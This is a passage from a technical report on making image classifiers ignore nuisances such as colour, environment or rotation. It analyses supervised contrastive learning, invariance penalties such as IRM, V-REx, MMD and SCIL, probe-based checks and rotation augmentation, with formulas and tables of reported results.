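Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, derive how much of the self-supervised loss is necessary. Let α now be its share of the total, m the number of classes and n the number of pictures per class. The solution avoids collapse if and only if

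α > (mn − 1 + E) / (mn − n + nE), where E = exp(m / ((m − 1)τ))

The proof assumes balanced classes and an embedding with at least mn − 1 dimensions. In practice, n is the number of pictures per class in a batch. On CIFAR-10, the measured spread within classes matched the formula for batches with 10, 50 and 200 pictures per class, although the embedding had only 128 dimensions. The next table gives the smallest α that avoids collapse with 64 pictures per class.

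| Temperature | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.833 |

A small self-supervised share of the loss is enough at a temperature of 0.1, but at a temperature of 1 the loss must be mostly self-supervised for a ten-class problem. The share must also be larger for small batches, because α must always exceed 1/n.

Too much spread within classes can reduce accuracy. For the solutions in this theory, the variance within classes and the variance between them sum to 1, so increasing one reduces the other. Lee and colleagues trained encoders on 100 classes of ImageNet and tested them on 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with no self-supervised loss, 69.1% at α = 0.5 and 63.1% with the self-supervised loss alone. They also advise against the spreading loss of Chen and colleagues, because on its own it can place pictures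 of different classes closer together than pictures of the same class.

These experiments measure how well an encoder transfers to new tasks. Avoiding collapse matters less for a classifier that will be used for only one task and has to ignore one known nuisance. For such a classifier, a self-supervised term may do harm if its views leave the nuisance unchanged.

### Choosing the batch size and temperature

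Khosla and colleagues obtained their best results at a temperature of 0.1, and the theory of Lee and colleagues also supports low values. In Kutsuna's experiments on CelebA, however, SupCon did worst at 0.1 and best at 10. Gradients grow as the temperature falls, so a lower temperature also gives the contrastive loss more influence relative to the classification loss, unless the developer multiplies the contrastive loss by τ, as Khosla and colleagues did. This added influence alone does not explain why SupCon did worst at 0.1, because directly raising the contrastive loss's weight improved worst-group accuracy. A temperature that suits average accuracy on ImageNet may therefore be a poor choice for worst-group accuracy, so values both below and above 1 are worth trying.

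Larger batches provide more comparisons. Khosla and colleagues used batches of up to 6,144 pictures but found 2,048 sufficient for most purposes. Storing embeddings from earlier batches takes fewer resources. With 8,192 stored embeddings, a batch of 256 reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly higher than the largest batch reached without storage. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* points out that the push on each hard negative shrinks as the batch and the number of positives grow. But if the mix of pictures stays the same, the number of hard negatives grows in proportion to the batch, so the total push on them stays about the same.

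When a classifier must ignore a nuisance such as colour, the mix of groups in a batch matters more than the batch size. If group labels are available, drawing equal numbers from each group raises the share of same-class pairs that differ in colour from 9.5% to about half. However, it also repeats images from small groups more often, which makes them easier for the network to memorise. In Waterbirds, one pass of 4,795 draws would show each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 21 times, while each landbird on land would appear about once every three passes.

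## Penalties on what the embedding reveals about the environment

Correct-N-Contrast makes an encoder less sensitive to a nuisance through the choice of pictures to compare. An *invariance penalty* is another way to do this. It is a term that grows when the embeddings, or the best classifier on top of them, differ between environments. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalties below need to know which environment each training picture came from, such as the hospital or the rotation angle. They compare different properties of the environments, so they remove different shortcuts.

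### The environment term in SCIL

Supervised Contrastive Invariance Learning (SCIL), the method in *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, adds an environment term to SupCon. For an anchor i and another example j in a batch of B examples, write

ℓ_ij = s_ij/τ − log Σ_a exp(s_ia/τ)

where s is the cosine similarity, τ is the temperature (0.1 in SCIL), and the sum runs over the whole batch, including the anchor. The environment term is

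L_env = (1/B) Σ_i | (1/B) Σ_{p∈P(i)} ℓ_ip − (1/B) Σ_{q∈N(i)} ℓ_iq |

where P(i) contains the other examples from the anchor's environment and N(i) the examples from all other environments. Training minimises SupCon on the class labels plus α L_env. SCIL also trains a separate embedding to recognise the environment, but no term of the loss compares the two embeddings, and results on coloured digits were similar without the extra one.

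The term appears to make each anchor equally similar to its own environment and to the others. The paper proves that this is its zero point only if the two sets of examples are equally large. For each anchor, let

- δ_i be the mean of ℓ over the other environments minus its mean over the anchor's own;
- Λ_i be the average of those two means with the sign reversed, which is always positive;
- ρ_i be the number of examples from other environments minus the number from the anchor's own, divided by B − 1.

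Then

L_env = (B − 1)/(2B²) Σ_i |δ_i − 2ρ_iΛ_i|

With two equally common environments, ρ is almost zero, so the term vanishes when δ is almost zero for every anchor. With three, ρ is about 1/3 and the term vanishes only when δ = ⅔Λ. For that to happen in a batch of 2,048, every anchor's average cosine similarity would have to be at least 0.5 higher with images from the other environments than with images from its own.

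No encoder can achieve this in a large batch. Let m_k be the mean embedding of environment k, and suppose that K environments are equally common. Averaged over all anchors, the similarity to other environments minus the similarity to the anchor's own is

(|Σ_k m_k|² − K Σ_k |m_k|²) / (K(K − 1))

apart from a small correction, because the sums leave out the anchor itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never positive. With three or more equally common environments, the term therefore stays above zero, and on its own it is lowest when all embeddings coincide. Only the loss on the class labels then keeps the classes apart. Dividing each sum by the size of its own set, instead of by B, would move the zero point back to δ = 0.

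The paper shows that δ_i equals z_i · (μ_other − μ_own)/τ, where z_i is the anchor's embedding and each μ is the mean embedding of one of the two sets. The term therefore depends on each environment's distribution only through its mean, so even δ = 0 does not make the embedding independent of the environment.

A small example shows what this can miss. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and take these values, each half the time:

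- environment A: (0.8, 0.6, 0) or (0.8, −0.6, 0);
- environment B: (0.8, 0, 0.6) or (0.8, 0, −0.6).

Both environments have the mean (0.8, 0, 0), so an anchor is on average equally similar to each. Yet the position of the zero in each embedding always reveals the environment. This *crossed example* is also a useful test for the other penalties.

### The inverse contrastive loss

Akash, Lokhande and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Invariant Representations using Inverse Contrastive Loss*, reversed the usual roles of attraction and repulsion. Their loss pushes apart pictures with similar nuisance values and pulls together pictures with different ones. For two embeddings at distance d, the loss is

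- exp(a − b d) if the nuisance values differ by at most r;
- d² otherwise.

The constants a and b control the repulsion. The radius r lets the loss handle a continuous nuisance. If r is 15 degrees, digits rotated by 20 and 30 degrees repel each other, while digits rotated by 20 and 60 degrees attract.

The repulsion prevents a failure that Akash and colleagues observed with an earlier penalty. They wanted an MNIST encoder that kept the handwriting style and discarded the digit. The earlier penalty compressed all embeddings without using the digit labels. Images of the same digit started close together, so strong compression turned them into tight clusters and made the digit easier to identify from the embedding.

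For a nuisance with two equally common values, they prove that the loss equals the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions, plus an energy term that discourages collapse. A low total does not guarantee that the distributions match, however. The average squared distance between embeddings from two environments is

|m_1 − m_2|² + v_1 + v_2

where m is an environment's mean embedding and v its variance, summed over the coordinates. The repulsion acts only within each environment. The loss therefore links the two environments only through their means, and in the crossed example it has the same value as if B had exactly A's distribution.

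The loss also does not use the class labels, so it pulls a cow on grass towards a camel on sand in the same way as towards a cow on sand. If the nuisance is correlated with the label, this works against the classification loss.

### Matching whole distributions

MMD can detect differences that the means do not show. For embeddings x and x′ from one environment and y and y′ from another, it is

MMD = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

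where E is the average over random pairs and the *kernel* k measures how similar two embeddings are. If k(x, y) is the dot product x · y, MMD is the squared distance between the two means, and it is zero in the crossed example. If k is Gaussian, exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

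CORAL = |C_1 − C_2|² / (4d²)

where C_1 and C_2 are the covariance matrices of the two environments, d is the number of coordinates, and |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. Common implementations also penalise the difference between the means. CORAL detects the crossed example, because the second coordinate varies only in A and the third only in B. It misses distributions that differ in shape but share their mean and covariance. For instance, a coordinate that is always 1 or −1 has the same mean and variance as one that is 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise.

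Another approach trains an *adversary*, a second network that tries to predict the environment from the embedding. The adversary minimises its own cross-entropy L_adv, while the encoder and the classifier head minimise

L_class − λ L_adv

so the encoder gains when the adversary does badly. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) is the standard version. With two equally common environments and the best possible adversary, L_adv equals log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two embedding distributions. This divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. A real adversary has limited capacity and has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step. A poor L_adv may therefore mean only that this adversary failed. Akash and colleagues note that penalties without an adversary have a similar weakness, because their approximations often leave information that even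 a modest adversary can recover.

These methods pursue full independence between the embedding and the environment, which is the wrong target if the classes are not equally common everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which half the examples are positive in one environment and 90% in the other. Full independence forces equal rates of "positive" predictions, so a classifier that is perfect in the first environment predicts "positive" half the time in the second, where its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. (They give the limit as 20%, but a classifier can get all the negatives and five ninths of the positives right.)

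An embedding can also be fully independent of the environment and still encode a shortcut. In the original Colored MNIST, half the digits are red and half green in both training environments, and only the link between colour and label differs. An embedding that encodes only colour therefore has the same distribution in both environments, so MMD, CORAL, SCIL's term and an adversary would not penalise it. In SCIL's experiments, by contrast, the coloured digits are shades of red in one training environment and shades of green in the other. Colour identifies the environment there, so SCIL's term can penalise an embedding that encodes it.

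Both problems disappear if the developer computes the penalty separately within each class, or gives the adversary the label as an extra input. The penalty then encourages the embedding to be independent of the environment given the label. In Colored MNIST, the distribution of colour within a class differs between the two training environments, so such a penalty can detect the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that these methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as their own. They add that the methods fail if the mix of digits within a class changes between environments, because even a perfect encoding of shape would then have a different distribution in each environment.

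Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, compared penalties with and without the label on images of the digits 5, 6 and 9. Their penalty used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence between two variables. Each digit had two colours of its own in training. In the hardest test, the digits exchanged colours, and an ordinary network did worse than chance. With a penalty on the colour information left once the label is known, the network quickly reached about 95% on every test set, but later in training it began to overfit the colours. With a penalty on all colour information, accuracy took up to 30 epochs to pass 90%. Their explanation is that the penalty without the label also acts against the information that colour and digit share, which the classification loss encourages the network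 to keep.

### Equal risks and a shared best classifier

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) does not compare embeddings at all. It compares the *risk* R_e, which is the average loss in environment e, and minimises

mean of R_e over environments + λ × variance of R_e over environments

The idea is that a shortcut works better in some environments than in others, so a classifier that relies on it has unequal risks.

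Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains an encoder φ and a single classifier head w to minimise the total risk Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), under the condition that no other head on the same encoder would have a lower risk in any training environment. This is hard to compute, because checking the condition means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment whenever the encoder changes.

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered the distance between the shared head and the best head for each environment. This distance behaves badly. As an encoder reduces its use of a spurious input towards zero, the best heads compensate with ever larger weights, so the penalty jumps instead of falling smoothly. They therefore measured how much the risk would change if the head changed slightly. Since the encoder can absorb any rescaling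 of the head, they fixed the head at the number 1 and minimised

Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ (dR_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here φ gives the classifier's output directly. The derivative is zero if scaling all outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the risk. For a two-class classifier, the derivative shows whether the outputs in each environment are too confident or too cautious overall.

The table gives both penalties for two rules on Colored MNIST. One rule uses only colour and assigns probability 0.85 to the class associated with that colour. The other does the same with shape, using probability 0.75.

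| Rule | Risk, 90% environment | Risk, 80% environment | Mean risk | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |

ERM selects the colour rule over the shape rule because its mean risk is lower. But the colour rule's probability of 0.85 is too low in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, and too high in the one where it is right 80% of the time, so both penalties are positive. Either method selects the shape rule over the colour rule once λ exceeds about 19.

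*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) sorts earlier methods by the three meanings of invariance defined in this report's opening section. The next table sorts the penalties described here in the same way.

| Penalty | What it compares between environments | Meaning of invariance |
|---|---|---|
| SCIL's environment term | Average similarity to each anchor | Full independence, through means only |
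| Inverse contrastive loss | Distances between embeddings | Full independence |
| CORAL | Covariances of the embeddings | Full independence |
| MMD, adversary | Whole distributions of embeddings | Full independence |
| CORAL, MMD or adversary within each class | The same, one class at a time | Independence given the label |
| V-REx | Average loss | Shared best classifier, indirectly |
| IRM, IRMv1 | Whether a different head would do better | Shared best classifier |

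In the original 2019 experiment on Colored MNIST, IRMv1 scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where ERM scored 17.1% and the greyscale network 73.0%. The result made IRM influential, but the comparison favoured IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the experimenters chose IRMv1's settings by its performance on data that included the test environment, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. The trained IRMv1 model was also only approximately invariant, because the probability of the label still differed between environments for its most extreme outputs.

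### How IRMv1 can miss the invariant predictor

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The label and both bits are +1 or −1. The shape bit differs from the label with probability α, and the colour bit differs from it with probability β. In their counterexample, α is 0.1 in every environment, while β is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

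Suppose the predictor outputs a when both bits are +1 and b when shape is +1 and colour is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite bits. Its loss is half the squared error. With an unlimited penalty weight, IRMv1 requires the derivative to be zero in every environment, which gives

a²(1 − α − β + 2αβ) + b²(α + β − 2αβ) = a(1 − α − β) + b(β − α)

Both sides are linear in β. If the equation holds for two values of β, it holds for all of them, so further environments with other values of β add no new condition. For α = 0.1, there are four solutions (a, b):

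- (0, 0), which predicts nothing;
- (0.8, 0.8), which ignores colour and is the answer that exact IRM gives;
- (0.956, 0.294), which uses colour;
- (0.294, 0.956), which also uses colour, in the opposite direction.

IRMv1 selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which is (0.956, 0.294). The output of this solution depends on colour even more than the output of the ERM solution, (0.938, 0.446).

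| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The original paper gives ERM's test loss as 0.28, but the outputs it lists for ERM give 0.30.)

The failure affects only the confidence of the predictions, since ERM, exact IRM and IRMv1 all predict the class that shape indicates and are right 90% of the time in every environment. With real digits, however, the shape is sometimes ambiguous to the network, and a stronger dependence on colour can then change the predicted class.

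Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on images with these probabilities, running each method 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. When the network processed shape and colour separately, as in the two-bit model, IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer. In the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the stronger cue, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM across the random settings, but the network with the lowest training objective had a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

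Sampling error can also make the unlimited penalty fail. With three training environments in which α is 0.25 and β is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the penalty selects the invariant predictor. If these probabilities change slightly, as they would in a finite sample (to α of 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, for example), it selects the constant zero, because no useful predictor satisfies all three conditions exactly. A moderate λ avoids this, but the theory does not determine which value to use.

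Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. In another of their constructions, two features each have a stable relation to the label, but the loss from using one varies with the environment. If that loss is low in every training environment, IRM selects that feature, although its worst-case loss over all environments is higher than the other's.

### Too few environments

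Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a model in which some features always have the same relation to the label, while d_e others change theirs from one environment to the next. All features follow normal distributions around means that depend on the label, and each environment supplies unlimited data. If the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM with a linear encoder finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, its solution relies on the changing features. A predictor built from those features alone can then satisfy IRM's condition and even have a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

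A shortcut can look stable when it combines several unstable features. Suppose two features, such as brightness and tint, each have variance 1. For positive examples, their means are (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the environments. But the sum of the features has a mean of 4 for positive examples in both, so its relation to the label is the same, and the IRM penalty does not rule it out. If the means for positive examples become (−3, −1) in a test environment, the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would have shown that the sum's relation to the label can also change.

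Two training environments may have been enough for Colored MNIST partly because it has only one changing feature. A collection of photographs could have hundreds of changing features and only a few environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for non-linear encoders. They construct a predictor that almost minimises the penalised objective and matches the invariant predictor on nearly all training data, but behaves like ERM in environments far from those in training. If the link between the changing features and the label reverses there, its accuracy is close to zero. This is possible because the penalty constrains the predictor only where there are training examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to V-REx and similar penalties. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the encoder to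 memorise them. The theorem is therefore less informative about environments that contain the same kinds of picture in different proportions.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss if, for every possible environment, there is a modified one in which the rest of the picture gives no information about the label beyond what the invariant feature gives. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the same wind and light in a studio with an empty background, where only the animal's appearance would help to name it. If every picture the classifier will receive shows an animal in its usual habitat, the condition fails, and a classifier that ignores the background loses useful evidence.

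### When the digit mix also changes

V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments, so it can penalise a good classifier when some environments are harder than others. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong for easy digits and 40% for hard ones, and easy digits make up 80% of one environment and 20% of the other. A classifier that recognises every shape correctly then has error rates of 16% and 34%, and V-REx penalises the difference. A classifier that relies on a colour cue that is wrong 25% of the time in both environments would receive no penalty.

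Wong and colleagues tested this on their two versions of Colored MNIST. Both have label noise that depends on the digit, and one also changes the mix of digits between environments. On simplified data, they calculated the V-REx penalty for a digit rule and a colour rule. When the mix was the same in every environment, the penalty was 0 for the digit rule and 0.0054 for the colour rule. When the mix differed, the penalties were 0.0011 and 0.0004, so V-REx favoured the colour rule.

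Weighted risk invariance (WRI) corrects for this by giving the environments the same effective mix before comparing their risks. It multiplies each example's loss by the density of that example's invariant features in the other environment. In the example above, easy digits have a combined weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in one environment and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the other. Hard digits also have a combined weight of 0.16 in both, so the shape reader's weighted errors are equal. The table gives test accuracy on images.

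| Method | Same digit mix (%) | Different digit mix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| WRI | 75.1 | 74.7 |

In practice, nobody knows in advance which features are invariant, so WRI has to estimate their density while it trains the classifier. It alternates between the two tasks, and this process is not guaranteed to converge. Wong and colleagues selected all models on validation data from the test environment, so the table shows how well the methods can perform when the developer has such data.

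Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, tested another penalty, ICorr, on the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues. ICorr penalises the variance across environments of the covariance between the classifier's output and the label. In the original problem, V-REx and ICorr both found the invariant predictor, with a loss of 0.18 in every environment, so the counterexample is specific to IRMv1's penalty. They then added random noise to both bits, with a different mean and variance in each training environment. With an unlimited penalty weight, IRMv1 and V-REx output zero for every input, while ICorr kept a loss of 0.18.

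ICorr works here because noise that is independent of the label leaves the covariance unchanged. It would probably not solve the problem Wong and colleagues describe. In the example with easy and hard digits, the covariance between the shape reader's ±1 output and the label is about 0.68 in one environment and 0.32 in the other, so ICorr would penalise the right rule. A developer choosing among these penalties therefore has to judge what else changes between environments besides the shortcut, such as the difficulty of the examples, the mix of classes or the amount of noise.

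### Checking the result with a probe

A low penalty in training does not show how much the embedding still reveals. A *probe* tests this directly.

1. Freeze the encoder and compute embeddings for pictures with known nuisance values.
2. Train a small classifier to predict the nuisance from the embeddings, using part of the pictures.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest, separately within each class, with equal numbers of each nuisance value.

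Separating the classes matters because the nuisance can be predicted from the label alone, as it could for 90% of the pictures in the cow example. Among cows only, with equal numbers on grass and sand, a perfect embedding of the animal should predict the background with 50% accuracy. This test is less precise when groups are small. If 25 cows on each background remain for step 3, the standard error is 7 percentage points.

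The probe should take its input from the same layer as the classifier. SCIL applies its penalty to the output of a projection network, but in its experiments on digits and tissue slides, the final classifier uses the layer before that network. A probe on the projected embedding could therefore fail to detect the environment even though the classifier still has access to that information.

A successful probe proves that the information is present. In expectation over new data, the information in the embedding about the nuisance is at least

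H(Z) − (cross-entropy of the probe)

where H(Z) is the entropy of the nuisance. For two equally common values, H(Z) is 0.693, so a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 shows that at least 0.09 nats remain. A probe that does no better than chance gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any embedding.

A linear probe can fail completely even when the environment is easy to identify from the embedding. In the crossed example, a logistic regression fitted to equal numbers from A and B learns zero weights and does no better than chance, because the two means are the same. A small network, or a linear probe on the squared coordinates, would identify the environment every time. This failure matters most for penalties that bring the means together, such as SCIL's, because they remove the differences that a linear probe detects.

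SCIL's largest experiment used 26 million images of single cells from 34 wells, the small containers in which the cells grow, with differences between wells as the nuisance. A linear probe, in this case a logistic regression trained on 60% of the embeddings, predicted the well less accurately from SCIL's embeddings than from those of the comparison methods. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* warns that the embeddings may still contain information about the well that a linear probe cannot find.

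A more convincing check uses several probes of increasing capacity, including a nearest-neighbour classifier and a network with one or two hidden layers, each trained on enough data. Running the same probes on an ERM encoder shows whether they can detect the nuisance when it is clearly present. If they predict colour with 99% accuracy from the ERM embedding and 52% from the penalised one, the penalty has removed most of the colour information these probes can use. If they fail on both, they are too weak to support any conclusion.

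A probe can recover the nuisance from an embedding trained with IRM or V-REx even when the penalty has worked, because the same classifier can be best in every environment while the embedding still encodes the nuisance. To check whether the best classifier is shared, the developer can freeze the encoder, fit a separate head in each environment, and test each head in the others. If it is shared, swapping the heads barely lowers accuracy. Where a program can recolour the test pictures, the developer can also change only the colour and count how often the prediction changes. This measures how much the classifier uses colour, rather than how much colour information the embedding contains.

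## Making a classifier ignore rotation

A short program can rotate any picture by any angle, so a developer can make examples at every angle from existing pictures, without new labels. The scene behind a cow or the stain on a tissue slide is harder to change once the picture has been taken.

Invariance penalties don't use this, since they only compare the angles already in the training data. They make little difference on Rotated MNIST, where the eight methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, including ERM, scored within 1.4 points of each other even at the two end angles.

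Only quarter-turns are exact on a square grid of pixels. Any other angle requires interpolation, which slightly blurs the picture, and the rotation leaves empty corners. The corners are harmless on MNIST, where the background is already black. On photographs, they reveal that software rotated the picture, and roughly how far. Masking every picture to a central circle, rotated or not, removes this cue.

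### Rotated copies as extra training data

In *rotation augmentation*, the program draws a new random angle α each time the network sees a picture x, turns the picture and keeps its label y. Training then minimises the average over the training pictures of

E_α loss(f(R_α x), y)

where f is the classifier, R_α turns a picture by α, and E_α is the average over the random angles. This needs no change to the network or the loss, and it makes a new angle familiar if the range covers it. But it only encourages invariance, and only at the angles in the range.

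The range of the random turns also matters if angle is correlated with the label. Suppose two classes are equally common, and one is always upright while the other is always at 45 degrees. After random turns of up to 30 degrees either way, the upright class covers −30 to 30 degrees and the other covers 15 to 75. They overlap only between 15 and 30 degrees, so a classifier that uses only the angle is still right 87.5% of the time. Turns drawn evenly from the full circle remove the correlation, because every final angle is then equally likely in both classes. If the original angle is recorded, the program can instead turn each picture upright and then draw a new angle from a smaller range.

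An early experiment shows that a classifier can lose accuracy when it has few training images at steep angles. In *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) rotated MNIST digits by 0 to 130 degrees in steps of 10. The 32,292 training digits included 324 at each angle from 90 to 110 degrees, but only 108 each at 120 and 130 degrees. They reported both the average accuracy and the accuracy at the worst angle.

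| Method | Worst angle (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3 | 93.6 |
| ERM, all angles drawn equally often | 80.2 | 94.8 |
| Group DRO | 79.3 | 94.8 |
| Adversary (DANN) | 80.3 | 95.1 |
| MMD | 82.8 | 95.6 |
| Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM-CML) | 88.7 | 96.7 |

The adaptive method lets the classifier adjust to the angle of the test digits instead of ignoring it. A second network turns each of 50 unlabelled test digits, all at the same angle, into a vector, and the classifier receives the average of these vectors as an extra input. When digits arrived one at a time, the method came close to its full accuracy within ten digits. All the test angles occurred in training, so the result concerns rare angles rather than new ones. The comparison also leaves out random rotation during training, which could have created more examples at the rare angles by rotating digits from the common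 ones.

The choice of training angles can have a larger effect than any of these methods. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, let training choose its own environments. Their method learns how often to draw each angle while it trains the classifier. The objective has three parts:

- the average loss over the drawn angles;
- the penalty of an existing method, such as IRM;
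- a term that keeps the drawing frequencies close to a fixed starting distribution.

The test digits were rotated by 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees and divided into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. IRM trained on 0 and 90 degrees was 65.8% accurate at its worst angle, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The adaptive version reached 94.2%.

Most of this gain probably comes from training on more of the test angles. The adaptive version ended up drawing all the angles about equally often, so it trained on every angle in the test, while IRM was trained without three of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the adaptive version would perform on angles outside its training range. Ordinary rotation augmentation also draws angles evenly, but the comparison doesn't include an ERM network trained that way.

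The colour result in the same study needs similar caution. On Colored MNIST, the adaptive version scored 72.3% and standard IRM 66.8%. But IRM reached 72.2% when Matymov and colleagues replaced one training environment with one where colour agreed with the label only 20% of the time, close to the 10% in the test data.

A developer can also rotate pictures at test time. The classifier processes K copies of the test picture, turned by equal steps around the full circle, and averages the outputs:

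f̄(x) = (1/K) Σ_k f(R_k x)

Rotating x by one of these steps only changes the order of the terms, so the average stays the same, apart from interpolation errors. Averaging takes K times the computation. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that a two-layer network trained on transformed copies missed its target in cases where a network with built-in symmetry succeeded. When the experimenters also averaged over the copies at test time, the first network matched the second.

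### Rotated copies as contrastive positives

Augmentation only trains the classifier to label each copy correctly, so the embeddings of one digit at two angles may stay far apart. A contrastive loss can pull them together if the alterations that create each picture's two views include random rotation, which gives every anchor a positive at a different angle. If the program draws angles uniformly from a range of width W, the two views differ by W/3 on average, which is 40 degrees for rotations of up to 60 degrees either way.

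The two views of an image must differ in whatever will change at test time, because a nuisance value that both views share can cause feature suppression. Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with colour in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*. They pretrained encoders on red and blue images of the digits 3 and 5, then fitted a linear classifier using 1% of the labels and tested it on green digits.

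| Pretraining | New colour (%) | Training colours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and blurring | 78.4 | 88.0 |
| The same, with an MMD penalty | 68.8 | 86.5 |
| The same, with an adversary | 70.0 | 84.6 |
| The same, with adaptive temperature | 81.9 | 94.5 |
| Crops, blurring and random colour changes | 97.8 | 97.6 |

Random colour changes raised accuracy on the new colour by 19.4 points, compared with 3.5 points for the adaptive temperature. That method pushes harder on negatives that seem to come from the anchor's own environment. It sets the temperature for each pair to

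τ_ij = τ₀ + b(1/N − w_ij)

with a lower limit, where N is the number of environments, τ₀ and b are settings, and w_ij is the estimated probability that both pictures come from the same one. With N = 2, τ₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the temperature is 0.34 for a negative with w = 0.9 and 0.66 for one with w = 0.1. If both have a similarity of 0.6 to the anchor, the loss pushes the first away about 4.6 times as hard.

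Lewis and colleagues treat the colour changes as an upper bound, because developers often do not know in advance how the test data will differ. Developers who know that rotation is the nuisance can add it to the views. The experiment did not test rotation, so the benefit there may be larger or smaller.

### Matching the same object across angles

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) tested whether linking rotated copies of a digit helps at angles outside the training range. The same digits appear at every angle in the data, so even ERM trains on rotated copies. The "perfect match" method also penalises the distance between embeddings of the same digit at different training angles. The table gives accuracy on digits at 0 and 90 degrees together.

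| Method | Trained on 15° to 75° (%) | Trained on 30°, 45°, 60° (%) | Trained on 30°, 45° (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.0 | 76.2 | 59.7 |
| IRM | 92.8 | 75.7 | 59.5 |
| Random pairs from the same class | 93.4 | 78.3 | 63.8 |
| MatchDG (estimated pairs) | 95.1 | 83.6 | 69.7 |
| Perfect match (true pairs) | 96.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 |

With only two training angles, linking true pairs raised accuracy by 20.7 points over training on the same copies unlinked. Accuracy still fell by 15.6 points as the training range narrowed, so the penalty did not replace the missing angles. The results combine 0 and 90 degrees, so they do not show accuracy at the worse angle. If the two are equally common in the test, an overall accuracy of 80.4% could mean as little as 60.8% at one of them.

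When a program rotates the images, it produces true pairs, meaning two pictures of the same object at different angles, without extra work. A set of photographs of different objects taken from different angles may not include two pictures of the same object. In that case, MatchDG estimates which pictures to pair.

1. Pair each picture at random with pictures of the same class from other environments.
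2. Train an encoder with a contrastive loss that uses these pairs as positives and other classes as negatives.
3. Every few epochs, replace each pair with the nearest picture of the same class in the embedding space.
4. After this training, compute the final pairs and train a classifier with cross-entropy plus a penalty on the distance between paired embeddings.

On the digits, 28.9% of MatchDG's pairs were true matches, compared with 15.8% for pairs based on an ERM network's embeddings. The method assumes that two pictures of the same class are more alike in the features that matter than two pictures of different classes, which may not hold for a class that contains very different objects.

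Aligning whole classes across environments is not enough if the mix within a class changes, as Arjovsky and colleagues noted. Mahajan and colleagues give an example in which a stable feature c determines the label, which is 1 if c is at least 0. The encoder sees x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 0 in the test. The objects also differ between the environments:

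- where a = 1, c lies between 1 and 3 for label 1, and between −2 and 0 for label 0;
- where a = 2, c lies between 0 and 2 for label 1, and between −3 and −1 for label 0.

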